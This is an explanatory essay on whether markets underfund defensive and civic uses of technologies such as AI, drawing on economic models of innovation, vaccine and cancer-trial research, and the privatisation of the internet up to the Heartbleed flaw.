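# Do markets neglect the defensive and civic uses of powerful technologies? Past cases and the outlook for AI

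## What does it mean to say that a technology drifts toward commercial uses?

A general-purpose technology has many uses across many industries and institutions. Examples include computer networks, satellite imaging, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). People have repeatedly worried that most of the money and talent in such technologies goes to uses that companies can sell, while uses that protect everyone or serve public life get less.

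Satellite imaging offers a small contrast between commercial and civic uses. In 2011 a company called RS Metrics began selling investors daily counts of the cars parked outside large American shops. Access to such data costs an estimated hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and the typical buyers are hedge funds, according to *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025). The funds can use the counts to bet on a retailer's next quarterly results. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the United States set up in the 1980s to forecast food crises, also relies on satellites, and aid agencies plan their relief around it. In February 2025 its website carried only a notice that the site and its data were "currently unavailable", according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down*. The service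 had gone offline that January and published only one report, in May, before it returned, compared with dozens a year previously, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online*. FEWS NET attributes the pause to a government review of foreign aid.

A government closed the famine service, so the contrast doesn't prove anything about markets, but it does show how each use is funded. Traders pay for car counts because they profit from them. People at risk of famine cannot pay for forecasts, so the forecasts last only as long as someone else funds them.

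### Commercial, defensive and civic uses

A commercial use is one that a supplier develops because identifiable customers will pay more than it costs. A defensive use prevents, detects or limits harm to people. A civic use serves public functions such as science, public information, accountability and collective decisions. Famine forecasting is both defensive and civic. Forethought's *AI tools for existential security* lists automated negotiation software as a possible AI tool. This would be a civic use because it could help groups find agreements they would otherwise miss.

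"Commercial" describes who pays and why, while "defensive" and "civic" describe what a product does, so a product can be both commercial and defensive. Companies sell door locks, smoke alarms and antivirus software at a profit. *AI safety needs startups* argues for selling safety products too, because revenue is a check on whether anybody wants them, but it grants that much critical non-profit work is hard to support commercially. The worry about drift is about the defensive and civic uses that are hard to sell because their beneficiaries cannot pay or have no reason to.

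Defensive and military technologies are different categories, though they sometimes overlap. A smoke alarm is defensive but has no military role, while a bomber is military but built to attack. As an example of overlap, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and spread knowledge of how to defend a city, hoping to make aggression impractical. Military technology can also work against civic life. Privacy International's *Blurring the Line* argues that systems with military origins are bringing continuous monitoring into everyday places.

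Older accounts of drift often concern the military. In *As technology goes democratic, nations lose military control*, FitzGerald and Parziale (2017) write that governments sponsored the most consequential breakthroughs of the twentieth century and used them for military advantage, whereas developers now focus more on hundreds of millions of ordinary users. This move from military to commercial uses does not by itself show whether people ended up better or worse protected.

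### Public goods, externalities and appropriability

Whether a use can pay for itself depends heavily on the kind of good it produces. Economists apply two tests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces to Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave in the 1950s: whether one person can use the good without leaving less for others, and whether the supplier can exclude people who do not pay. A loaf of bread is a private good because whoever eats it leaves less for others, and the baker can refuse to hand it over without payment. A streetlight is a public good because it shines equally on a neighbour who refused to contribute.

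A two-person example from the same encyclopedia illustrates the problem with public goods, which economists call free-riding. Bob and Sally would each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does, and the same is true for Sally. So neither pays, and they go without a station that would have left both better off.

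Several goods that matter for defence and public life come out differently on the two tests.

| Good | Can others use it too? | Can the supplier shut out non-payers? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vaccine dose | No, one person uses it up | Yes | Private |
| The community protection that vaccination gives | Yes | No | Public |
| A firewall program | Yes, another copy costs almost nothing | Yes, with a licence | Club good, like a cinema screening |
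| A published AI safety technique | Yes | No, once it is out | Public |
| An open satellite image | Yes | Not while it stays open | Public by the owner's choice |

A vaccination produces both a private good and a public one. The patient pays for protection from a disease, and the neighbours become less likely to catch it whether or not they paid. Markets will therefore supply some community protection as a by-product, and the amount depends on how many people want the vaccine for themselves. So a market won't necessarily neglect a use just because it is defensive.

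The row for the safety technique is a simplification. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that knowledge from safety research tends to spread through the field, even where intellectual property delays it. But when one laboratory uses the computing power, funding and specialist staff needed to produce that knowledge, less is left for the others. A developer thus bears private costs for a result that its rivals share. Some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, which gives companies and countries a reason to keep those techniques secret.

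Goods can also change category. Radio was a public good until digital technology made it easy to lock out listeners who had not paid. The owner of a satellite archive can likewise lock out non-payers by requiring a password.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A factory's smoke harms people downwind, and a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door for free. Public goods always create externalities, but an externality can exist without a public good. Pollination is not a public good, because the bees can pollinate only so many trees and the beekeeper could move the hives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The developer doesn't pay for the harm to victims, so it has less reason to prevent it.

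Appropriability is the share of an innovation's total benefit that its developer can collect as revenue. For example, a restaurant that invents a popular dish earns nothing when its imitators sell it. The share is usually small. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises an estimate by William Nordhaus that innovators in American business since the Second World War have captured about 2.2% of the surplus they created. This is an average over innovations in general, including very profitable ones, so it cannot explain why defensive and civic uses would lose out to commercial ones. For that, developers must capture a smaller share of the benefit from defensive and civic uses than from the commercial uses they compete with. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses an economic model to derive one such problem, in which the company supplying an AI model may underinvest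 in safety because it is not fully paid for the benefit.

### Four different claims

People who say that a technology has drifted toward commerce may mean any of four things:

- The share of effort going to defensive and civic uses falls.
- The absolute amount of that effort falls.
- The amount is lower than would be best for society.
- The protection or public service arrives too late.

Strictly, "drift" describes only the falling share. Most calls for public money depend on a shortfall or a delay, and a falling share implies neither. The invented figures below describe a technology whose commercial uses grow rapidly.

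| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 100 | 1,000 |
| Spending on defensive and civic uses | 20 | 100 |
| Their share of the total | 20% | 10% |
| Spending on them that would be best for society | 20 | 100 |
| Serious threats in existence | 2 | 6 |
| Threats with a working protection | 2 | 6 |

The share halves, but the amount grows fivefold, matches the best amount in both years, and leaves no threat without a protection. This could happen with flood warnings, because a river needs roughly the same number of gauges however many shops open along its banks. If the best amount in year 10 were 300 instead of 100, spending would be 200 short, even though the share and the amount would be the same as before. If the best amount were still 100, but one protection took five years to develop and work on it began in year 8, spending in year 10 would look right, but people would still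 be exposed until year 13.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For share and amount, the evidence is budgets, staff numbers and research output over time. The amount can rise while the share falls, as happened with US federal research funding. It rose from about $27 billion in 1965 to $86 billion in 2023, in 2017 dollars, according to *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022*, published by NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. But its share of all research funding fell from 63% to 34%, because business funding grew almost tenfold. The trend also depends on the measure used. Federal funding for research and product development combined fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, as NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) reports. Federal funding is also a rough measure of defensive and civic work, since it pays for weapons research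 too, and companies fund some protective research themselves.

By one measure, the share of AI research devoted to safety has risen, the opposite of what a drift toward commercial uses would predict. AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, and to detect and limit the harm when they do not. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. But conference papers leave out most of what companies do, and other measures are less encouraging. Based on staffing, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluded that investment in safety roles resembled a rounding error beside the money spent on making systems more powerful.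 Both findings can be right, because a share can grow quickly and still be small, as ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found in worldwide publication data up to 2023.

Donors, at least, are also giving more money to AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the largest of them, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025 and expects it to give $1 billion in 2026, though both figures are rough guesses. Donations are hard to interpret as evidence about markets, however, because they may grow where donors think markets have left a gap.

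To show a shortfall, someone has to estimate the best amount to spend, and people disagree widely about it. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* takes 1.8% of GDP as a baseline for what purely self-interested people should want to spend, then more than doubles it to include the concern for strangers that foreign-aid budgets reveal. A reader's reply to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so a factor of a thousand) objects that a similar calculation values a life at $10 million, when some charities in poor countries save one for about $5,000. That is a good reason for a donor to look at those charities, but it does not show that spending on AI safety is high enough, since societies may spend too little on both. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues more modestly from the nature of the work. It holds that exploratory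 safety research has large spillovers and heavy upfront costs, and that people should strongly suspect an undersupply, though this argument does not indicate how large the shortfall is.

To show that a protection came late, we need to know when the dangerous capability reached people who would misuse it and when a working protection reached the people exposed. We also need some reason to think that earlier funding would have closed the gap, because some protections depend on scientific discoveries that funding can't guarantee by a given date.

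### The choice of cases

The main historical cases for the drift are computer networks, satellite imaging and biotechnology. People who already suspected the pattern chose these cases by looking for technologies in which commerce had overtaken a public purpose. Someone who suspects a different pattern can find different cases. The economist Tyler Cowen picks the horse, the railroad, the airplane and nuclear power, and concludes that new technologies eventually become weapons or instruments of war, which is nearly the opposite drift.

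The three cases here were hand-picked, so they can't show how common neglect is. To measure that, a researcher would have to choose the technologies before looking at what became of them, and count those whose protective uses flourished along with the rest. The cases can still show how neglect arises when it does, who noticed it, and whether anything reversed it.

### Why timing may matter more for AI

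When a technology changes slowly, society can often tolerate a late response. Suppose a protection takes three years to build once a threat appears. If a new threat appears every twenty years, people are exposed for three years in twenty. If one appears every year, defenders are always about three threats behind, even if they spend the right amount. AI may be closer to the second case, because developers release new models often and a single model can improve many kinds of attack at once.

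Preparing early is also harder than it sounds. Blomquist and colleagues note that some important safety measures may themselves require advanced AI, which would leave only a short time to build them, after the capability exists and before someone misuses it. Civic tools can have deadlines too. Forethought suggests that better coordination tools could help developers and governments agree to go slowly enough to be confident that AI is safe, but the tools would have to be in use before those decisions are made. Such concerns motivate proposals to change the order in which inventions arrive.

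The same speed could help defenders if AI shortens the research behind a new vaccine or software fix. But hospitals, utilities and legislatures would still have to test and adopt the results, and there is less reason to expect those steps to speed up as much.

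## Why would a market put too little into defensive and civic uses?

The usual economic explanation begins with research that benefits people who did not pay for it. Richard Nelson (1959), in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, observed that a company paying for basic research cannot tell in advance which industries will use the results. Many of the uses are in industries where the company does not operate, so other firms benefit. Nelson expected basic research to come mainly from companies with many different products, because they are more likely to be able to use whatever they find.

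In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow explained why researchers cannot simply sell their results. Suppose an engineer discovers that a common water filter fails in hot weather. A waterworks cannot judge what her discovery is worth until she explains it, and after that it has no reason to pay. If she invents a better filter she can patent it, but then she will charge for a design that costs nothing to share, and some towns will go without. Research is also risky, and inventors can rarely insure themselves against failure. Arrow concluded that private companies would do too little research, especially basic research.

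Drug research shows how much investment can depend on whether companies can charge for what they discover. Once cheap copies of a drug are on sale, a company that proves the drug also works against a second disease has trouble charging for that discovery, because doctors can prescribe the copies. In *Missing Markets for Innovation*, Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025) compared research into new uses for existing drugs when companies could enforce their intellectual property and when they could not. Investment nearly stopped when they could not, and the researchers estimated the value of the missing research in the trillions of dollars.

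Nelson and Arrow were mostly concerned with the amount of research. But companies can collect a larger share of the benefits from some projects than from others, which also affects the direction of research. For example, suppose two projects each cost 100 and bring society 300. If a company could collect 150 from the first and 60 from the second, it would pursue only the first. A 20% tax credit for all research spending would cut both costs to 80, and the company would still turn down the second. General support for research can therefore increase the total without correcting the direction.

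### A model with two technologies

In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu models an economy with two technologies that can partly replace each other, such as preventing a disease and curing it. The number of scientists is fixed, which separates the direction of research from its total amount. Scientists own their inventions and earn the profit from selling them, so a scientist's income depends on how many inventions she can produce, how many units of each she can sell, and her profit per unit. Scientists keep moving to the better-paid technology until both pay the same.

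A larger market lets an inventor sell more units. But a sector that produces more has to accept lower prices, which makes inventions for that sector less valuable. The effect of market size is stronger than the effect of price when the two technologies can easily replace each other. The evidence that inventors follow the market is fairly strong. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found in earlier work that a 1% larger market for a type of drug came with about 4% more new drugs of that type. Acemoglu also cites Walker Hanlon's study of the American Civil War, when a naval blockade cut off Britain's supply of American cotton. Patents for machines to spin other varieties, mainly Indian, jumped, while patents for weaving did not.

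A higher markup raises the profit on each unit but reduces the number sold. In Acemoglu's model, the gain usually outweighs the loss, so scientists move into the technology with the higher markup. Externalities, by contrast, do not affect a scientist's income. An engineer who improves a petrol engine does not earn less because the engine emits carbon dioxide.

To find the best direction, Acemoglu imagines a planner who can reassign scientists but cannot change prices. The planner counts effects on outsiders and does not care which inventors collect the profit. Let n be the ratio of advances in technology 2 to advances in technology 1. Acemoglu's result, slightly rearranged, is:

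n(best) / n(market) = [ (m₁ / m₂) × (1 − τ₂) / (1 − τ₁) ]^( σ / (1 − δσ) )

Here m is the share of each dollar of sales left after the cost of making the product, so a markup of 1 gives an m of one half. The variable τ is the harm an advance does to outsiders, as a fraction of the output it adds, and is negative if outsiders gain. The variable σ measures how easily one technology can replace the other, and δ is the strength of path dependence.

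If both technologies have the same markup and neither affects outsiders, the bracket equals 1 and the market splits scientists between them correctly. That holds even if inventors capture only a tiny part of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated they do, because only differences between the technologies matter. If technology 1 protects bystanders, τ₁ is negative, the bracket falls below 1, and the market puts too many scientists on technology 2.

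Path dependence works through scientists' productivity. Suppose one technology has four times as many past advances as the other and the two are otherwise alike. In the model, a scientist working on it produces 4^δ times as many new advances. If δ is 0.5, she is twice as productive, so the early lead attracts more scientists, who extend it. But as a technology pulls ahead, its products get cheaper, which makes the next invention less profitable. The lead grows without limit only if δ is greater than 1/σ, in which case research on the other technology eventually stops. Below that threshold, the ratio of advances stabilizes, but path dependence is still harmful because it raises the exponent in the formula and so magnifies any difference in markups or outside effects.

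### Prevention and cure

Acemoglu applied the model to American health care, with prevention as technology 1 and cure as technology 2. He estimated markups of 0.46 for preventive technologies and 1.70 for curative ones between 1980 and 2016. At those markups, a preventive product that costs $100 to make would sell for $146, and a curative one for $270. Profit is then about 32 cents per dollar of preventive sales and 63 cents per dollar of curative sales, so the bracket is about one half. With his estimates of σ and δ, the best ratio of curative to preventive technology is 43% to 45% of the actual ratio. He estimated the resulting welfare loss at about 5% or 6% of health-care consumption.

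Path dependence contributes almost nothing to this result. Acemoglu estimated its strength, δ, at 0.07 using five-year periods and at zero using ten-year periods. These estimates suggest that an early lead for cure over prevention would not be hard to reverse. δ was higher in the other fields he studied, at about 0.23 for industrial automation and between 0.14 and 0.19 for clean and dirty car technology.

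He also based the calculation on health gains instead of markups. Using published studies of 71 technologies, he found that a dollar spent on prevention bought about 60% more healthy life than a dollar spent on cure. On this basis the best ratio is nearly 60% of the actual one, which is a smaller correction, but the estimated welfare loss is 17% to 18%. The two methods measure the same problem, so their losses should not be added together. The loss estimates differ threefold, which shows how much they depend on the method.

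The inputs are rough, and Acemoglu calls the results suggestive. He took the markups from the accounts of listed companies, counting basic health providers, diagnostics firms and vaccine makers as preventive, and large drug companies and makers of high-tech equipment as curative. The accounts do not separate the products of a company that sells both kinds. Markups based on accounting profits were 0.51 and 1.35, a narrower gap. He estimated σ and δ from medical articles on 279 diseases because detailed data on preventive and curative research were not available. The estimates therefore describe how research responds to the burden of each disease, and may be a poor guide to how research shifts between prevention and cure.

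Estimating the welfare loss from skewed medical innovation also requires the relative size of the curative and preventive sectors. In his *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu counts all outpatient care and social assistance as prevention, along with diagnostic and biological products. On that measure, curative sales are 13% as large as preventive sales, although curative patents outnumber preventive ones by 16 to 1. Outpatient clinics treat many people who are already ill, so this measure surely overstates the size of the preventive sector.

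I would trust the sign of the result more than its size, since the markups and the health gains point the same way.

The health figures are also limited because they compare two defensive uses, prevention and cure, which both reduce harm. They are evidence that markets favour protection sold after the harm over protection sold before it, but they do not compare defensive uses with purely commercial ones.

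### Why a drug can earn more than an equally effective vaccine

*Preventives Versus Treatments* (Kremer and Snyder, 2015) offers one reason why prevention earns less. Suppose 100 people each have a 19% chance of catching a disease that does $100 of harm. A company could develop either a vaccine or a drug, both of which work perfectly and cost nothing to make. It could sell the vaccine to all 100 people for $19 each, their expected loss, and earn $1,900. Or it could wait until 19 people fall ill and sell each of them the drug for $100, which also earns $1,900.

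Now suppose that 10 of the people are certain to catch the disease and the other 90 have a 10% chance. The company still expects 19 patients and $1,900 from the drug. But it does not know who is at high risk, so it must set a single price for the vaccine. At $100 only the 10 high-risk people buy, and at $10 everybody does, so it earns $1,000 either way. The drug earns more because everyone who has caught the disease will pay the same for a cure, whereas people's risks differ before it strikes.

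The company may then make the wrong choice. If the drug costs slightly less than $1,900 to develop and the vaccine slightly more than $1,000, it develops the drug, although the vaccine would remove the same harm for almost $900 less. If the drug instead costs slightly more than $1,900, the company develops neither.

The gap widens as the disease gets rarer, provided the risk stays concentrated. Kremer and Snyder extend the example by adding 900 people with a 1% risk, then 9,000 with a 0.1% risk:

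| People | Expected cases | Earnings from the drug | Earnings from the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | $1,900 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 28 | $2,800 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | 37 | $3,700 | $1,000 |

Some real diseases resemble the example. Using data on risk in the American population, Kremer and Snyder calculated that an HIV vaccine would earn only 26% as much as a treatment, or 38% after allowing for the lower incomes of people at higher risk. For human papillomavirus, which is far more common, a vaccine and a treatment would earn nearly the same. Across diseases, they found that those with concentrated risk were up to 40 percentage points less likely to have a vaccine, but no less likely to have a drug. This is a correlation, and some of these diseases may be harder to vaccinate against.

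The bias can also favor prevention. If people differ mainly in how badly a disease hurts them, and learn this only after catching it, the company has trouble setting one price for the drug, so the vaccine earns more. The theory predicts that prevention earns less than treatment when customers know their own risk in advance and the seller does not.

### Research that pays off slowly

Prevention also takes longer to test. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A private company paid for a trial in patients with advanced cancer, which took 3 years. The US National Cancer Institute paid for a trial in patients with early cancer, which took 18 years because researchers had to wait much longer to see who survived. A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file for it at the time of discovery. A company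 that filed on the day each trial began would have had 17 years of protected sales left after the short trial and 2 after the long one. A 1984 law gives some companies back part of the lost time, up to five years.

To see whether this discourages research, Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011 with patients' survival rates. They divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer, and used five-year survival as a sign of how long a trial would take. The number of trials by stage was:

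| Aim or stage | Trials |
|---|---|
| Prevention | About 500 |
| Localised cancer | 6,083 |
| Regional cancer | 10,404 |
| Metastatic cancer | 11,923 |
| Recurrent cancer | 17,679 |

For prevention, the article's text gives fewer than 500 trials, but its chart gives 523. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 8.7% fewer trials.

Long waits for results seem to hold back research on early cancers more than a shortage of treatment ideas or weaker demand from patients does. Budish and colleagues checked this with leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators accept blood-cell counts as early evidence that a drug works, so companies need not wait for deaths. In these cancers, higher survival rates were not associated with fewer trials.

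Society also prefers an early cure to a late one, so companies are sometimes right to avoid slow projects. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private trials with public ones. Both were rarer where patients survived longer, but the drop was steeper for private trials, as one would expect if companies are too reluctant to wait. About half the trials had no recorded sponsor, which weakens the comparison. Case histories support the same conclusion. US regulators had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six relied either on early evidence of this kind or on publicly funded trials. The study could not separate the effect of expiring patents from that of impatient managers.

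Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits for results, a loss worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. They describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope. The figure also overstates the loss from the market's bias, because it counts all the years of life that shorter trials would have saved, and even a perfectly patient funder would run fewer trials that take 18 years.

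### The case for the market

Commercial growth can make protection cheaper. Phone makers put motion sensors in handsets to rotate the screen, and demand for phones drove down the sensors' price. Google now uses the sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes and warn people nearby. No seismological agency could have afforded to put a sensor in so many homes. The savings can be large. If a $100 part gets 20% cheaper each time total production doubles, it costs about $11 after ten doublings, and an agency with the same budget can buy nine times as many.

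In Acemoglu's model, commercial work can help defensive and civic uses, because advances in each technology make scientists in the other more productive. The help is greatest when path dependence is weak, as he found it to be in health, though his equation assumes the size of the spillover and does not measure it separately. Commercial spending covers only what the two uses share. Someone still has to pay for an earthquake warning system's software and for the work of deciding when to send a warning. Attackers can buy the cheap parts too, and a booming industry may hire away the specialists defenders need.

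Many buyers also have good reasons to pay for protection themselves. A company that owns a warehouse loses money if it burns down, so it installs sprinklers, and its insurer may insist on them. Insurers can solve the pricing problem in Kremer and Snyder's example too. An insurer that covered all 100 people would save $1,900 in claims by vaccinating them, and would not need to know who was at high risk. But Kremer and Snyder find that insurers and governments reduce the bias without removing it if they negotiate the price after the drug company has paid for its research. By then the company can't recover that money by refusing to sell, so the buyer can push the price down.

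Buyers also tend to pay only for protection against their own losses. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. It has little reason to spend more than that on prevention unless the law requires it to spend more or to carry enough insurance to cover the damage.

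The remaining objection, which Acemoglu takes seriously, is that governments may choose worse than markets. He assumes that companies and scientists are better than officials at trying out new methods, and he cites many failed attempts by governments to pick winning industries. He also cites research finding that traditional US Defense Department contracts had become less effective, while more open-ended funding produced more successful innovations. The cancer trials give sceptics some support too, because public funders also ran fewer trials where survival was high, though the pattern was weaker than among companies.

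Acemoglu replies that a government can correct some distortions without guessing which invention will work. If it can measure a difference in markups or the damage done by pollution, it can change the rewards and leave the inventing to others. This is persuasive for carbon emissions, which people can measure, but less so for protective tools that nobody has built yet, because they have no markups and their benefits are largely guesswork.

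Critics may also say that the direction of research matters less than its amount, or less than the cost of interfering. Acemoglu replies that this is a quantitative question. In addition to his figure for health, he estimates losses of about 1% for automation and 2% to 3% for energy (counting only climate damage within the United States). He did not estimate the cost of correcting them, so he answers only part of the objection. He also leaves open how to stop interest groups from capturing the programmes, which he acknowledges has been a problem in the past.

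### When theory predicts neglect

Markets are likely to neglect defensive and civic uses when developers capture less of the benefit from them than from competing commercial work. Four conditions make this more likely.

The benefits may be spread across too many people for a seller to charge them. A flood forecast worth $2 to each of 50 million people is worth $100 million in total, but none of them would pay the $20 million it costs. Budish and colleagues give the example of a trial of whether a particular pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No company would fund it for profit, because anyone could use the answer for free. The problem is smaller when one buyer bears much of the loss, as the warehouse owner does.

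Markets may put too little into defenses against a rare danger when a seller must survive for years between emergencies, when customers have no experience by which to judge the product, or when the worst losses exceed what a company or its insurer could pay. Rarity alone is not enough to cause this, since most houses never burn down and people still buy smoke alarms. In Kremer and Snyder's example, rarity makes the vaccine less profitable because most people's risk is tiny while a few people's is high.

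The payoff may be distant. If a protection takes 15 years to prove, most of its patent term will have passed before it earns anything, and managers who want quick returns will value it even less. Faster ways of showing that a protection works can help a good deal, as blood-cell counts did for leukaemia, provided the early evidence predicts the result people care about.

The people who need protection may have little money. Acemoglu cites evidence that medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. He also cites Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry, who found that crop breeders concentrate on pests that matter in the United States and other Western countries. They estimated that research better suited to conditions in poorer countries could raise world farm output by about 58%. Stronger patents would not solve this problem, because they help sellers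 charge the people who benefit, and poor farmers, like people facing famine, cannot pay much.

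## What was lost and gained when computer networks became commercial?

The internet grew out of networks that the American government paid for and reserved for official or scholarly work. Between 1990 and 1995, companies took over its backbone and opened it to any use customers would pay for. We can therefore compare defensive and civic uses before and after the change, but commercialization may not explain every difference, because computers also became much cheaper in those years and the number of users grew rapidly.

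### From ARPANET to NSFNET

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency built ARPANET in the late 1960s so that its contractors could exchange data between different kinds of computer. Few universities could join: in 1979 the country had 120 university computer science departments, but only 15 of ARPANET's 61 sites were at those universities, according to Kesan and Shah's 2001 legal history, *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government research funder, responded with a second network, CSNET, which charged companies $30,000 a year and universities $5,000 or less, and eventually covered its own costs. The policy specialists Kahin and McConnell date the creation of the internet to 1983, when CSNET and ARPANET connected.

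In 1986 the NSF opened NSFNET to link five supercomputer centres. It soon became the internet's backbone, the long-distance network that linked regional networks and, through them, university campuses. When the NSF sought someone to run a faster version, it received three workable bids, of $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. It chose the lowest, a joint bid from IBM, MCI (a telephone company) and Merit (a network set up by Michigan's universities). The partners could bid so low because they meant to cover much of the cost themselves. By 1990 the NSF was paying less than $3 million of the backbone's roughly $10 million annual cost (Kahin 1990, *Commercialization of the Internet*). MCI had laid fibre-optic cable with far more capacity than telephone calls could fill, and it wanted experience in carrying data.

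An acceptable use policy governed what people could send over the backbone. It loosened in stages:

| Date | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|
| 1988 to mid-1990 | "Scientific research and other scholarly activities" |
| June 1990 | Research and education "in and among academic institutions" |
| February 1992 | Open research and education, including by companies' research arms if they took part in open scholarly work |
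| October 1992 | Other uses too, if they would tend to make the network better at supporting research and education |

After the seemingly trivial change of 1990, network providers stopped asking new customers for a scholarly purpose, Curran (2015) recalled in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*. The rules of February 1992, which Partan (1992) copied to a mailing list in *access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, still prohibited selling tickets to sports events. A company could announce a new product for use in research, but could not advertise. Stephen Wolff, who managed NSFNET, interpreted the rules generously. He let MCI's commercial email service connect on the grounds that researchers could then write to more people.

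### The handover

According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, Wolff thought the NSF should create demand for networks and then leave, because a government agency should not compete with viable businesses. Kahin, reporting on a March 1990 workshop at Harvard, added an economic reason for it to leave. The backbone was free to approved networks, so it drew away the customers that private networks needed to justify their investment, and its users had no reason to use it sparingly. The NSF could instead give the money to researchers, universities or regional networks and let them choose a supplier. But Kahin also noted that private suppliers were pursuing big cities that were cheap to wire and leaving remote campuses to the non-profit networks.

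Both political parties favoured private ownership. In December 1992 Al Gore, the incoming vice president, said that the private sector would build and mostly pay for the "information highways". Kesan and Shah point out that four telephone companies gave the Democrats $90,000 that same day. The gifts can't explain his support for private ownership, since a bill he introduced in 1989 already proposed to phase out the government network once commercial networks could replace it.

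The way the NSF went about it caused more trouble. In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a non-profit company, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), to run the backbone. Wolff agreed by letter that ANS could sign up commercial users, but neither side announced this. Competitors learned of it about a year later, after one of them asked to see the agreement. William Schrader, who ran the competitor PSI, compared the deal to "giving a federal park to K-mart". The NSF's inspector general later found no written reasons for the decision and no sign that anyone had reviewed it, but concluded that commercial traffic was consistent with the agency's mission.

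In 1991 PSI and two other companies created the Commercial Internet Exchange to exchange traffic without NSFNET's restrictions. ANS refused the exchange's standard terms and connected only in June 1992, after congressional hearings. Wolff feared that the internet would split in two. The NSF therefore planned for several competing backbones meeting at four exchange points, and it asked for public comments, which ran to more than 200 pages. It shut down its own backbone on 30 April 1995.

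Kesan and Shah assume that privatisation was right. Besides the secrecy and the favours to ANS, they criticise the NSF for not requiring large backbones to connect with small ones on fair terms. Mitchell Kapor, who headed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had asked for such a rule. Suppose one telephone company has 90 customers, another has 10, and neither's customers can call the other's. Anyone choosing a telephone will pick the larger company, even if it charges more. If the two connect, the larger company loses most of that advantage. The NSF also set no minimum performance for the exchange points, and they became congested. The biggest companies then built private links to each other, and smaller networks increasingly had to pay to connect. By 2000 five companies controlled 80% of the backbone, and the largest charged $875 per megabit, about double what its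 smaller rivals charged.

The market turned out better for customers than Kesan and Shah feared. WorldCom, which owned the largest network, went bankrupt in 2002, and by then companies had laid far more fibre than anyone needed. By 2015 large American buyers were paying less than a dollar per megabit. Level 3, a newcomer that Kesan and Shah described as shut out, became one of the biggest backbones. But it got there partly by buying one of the five in 2003, and Kesan and Shah had said that a company could become a large backbone only by buying one.

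### Security under public and private owners

Kesan and Shah also argue that the government missed a unique chance to build security and privacy into the network before handing it over. White House science advisers had called for work on security in 1987 and 1989. But in its 1991 law on high-performance computing, Congress asked for a network that protected copyright and could charge people for using copyrighted works. Kesan and Shah attribute this to lobbying by publishers and software companies, which had a lot to gain, while the benefits of security were spread across everyone, so nobody organised to demand it. This is free-riding again, in politics instead of markets. They overstate the contrast between copyright and security a little, because the same clause of the law also mentioned controls on access to databases, and the agencies did not develop the copyright technology either.

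The neglect of security began before the network became commercial. In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that disabled thousands of computers on what was still a research network. The government responded by funding a team to collect and circulate reports of security flaws, but the team did no fundamental research on preventing them. Critics of privatisation also gave security little thought. Cook (1993), in *What Should We Plan Given the Dilemma of the Network?*, proposed a public corporation to oversee the network, with fifteen governors representing groups such as schools, libraries and disabled users, but none for security.

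Commerce made security more important, because shops and banks now needed to send card numbers and passwords safely. Many relied on OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic between a website and its visitors. Anyone could copy it, so its developers could collect almost none of its value. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote in 2014 that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. The project also earned money from contracts, but always less than $1 million a year, and those clients mostly paid for support or for features they wanted themselves. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, though Marquess thought it needed at least six.

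In April 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL called Heartbleed. One computer can check that another is still connected by sending it a short message and its length, and asking for the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a single character, claim it was about 64,000 characters long, and receive that character followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's secret key. A volunteer had made the mistake, a second developer had missed it in review, and it had been in released versions for two years. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

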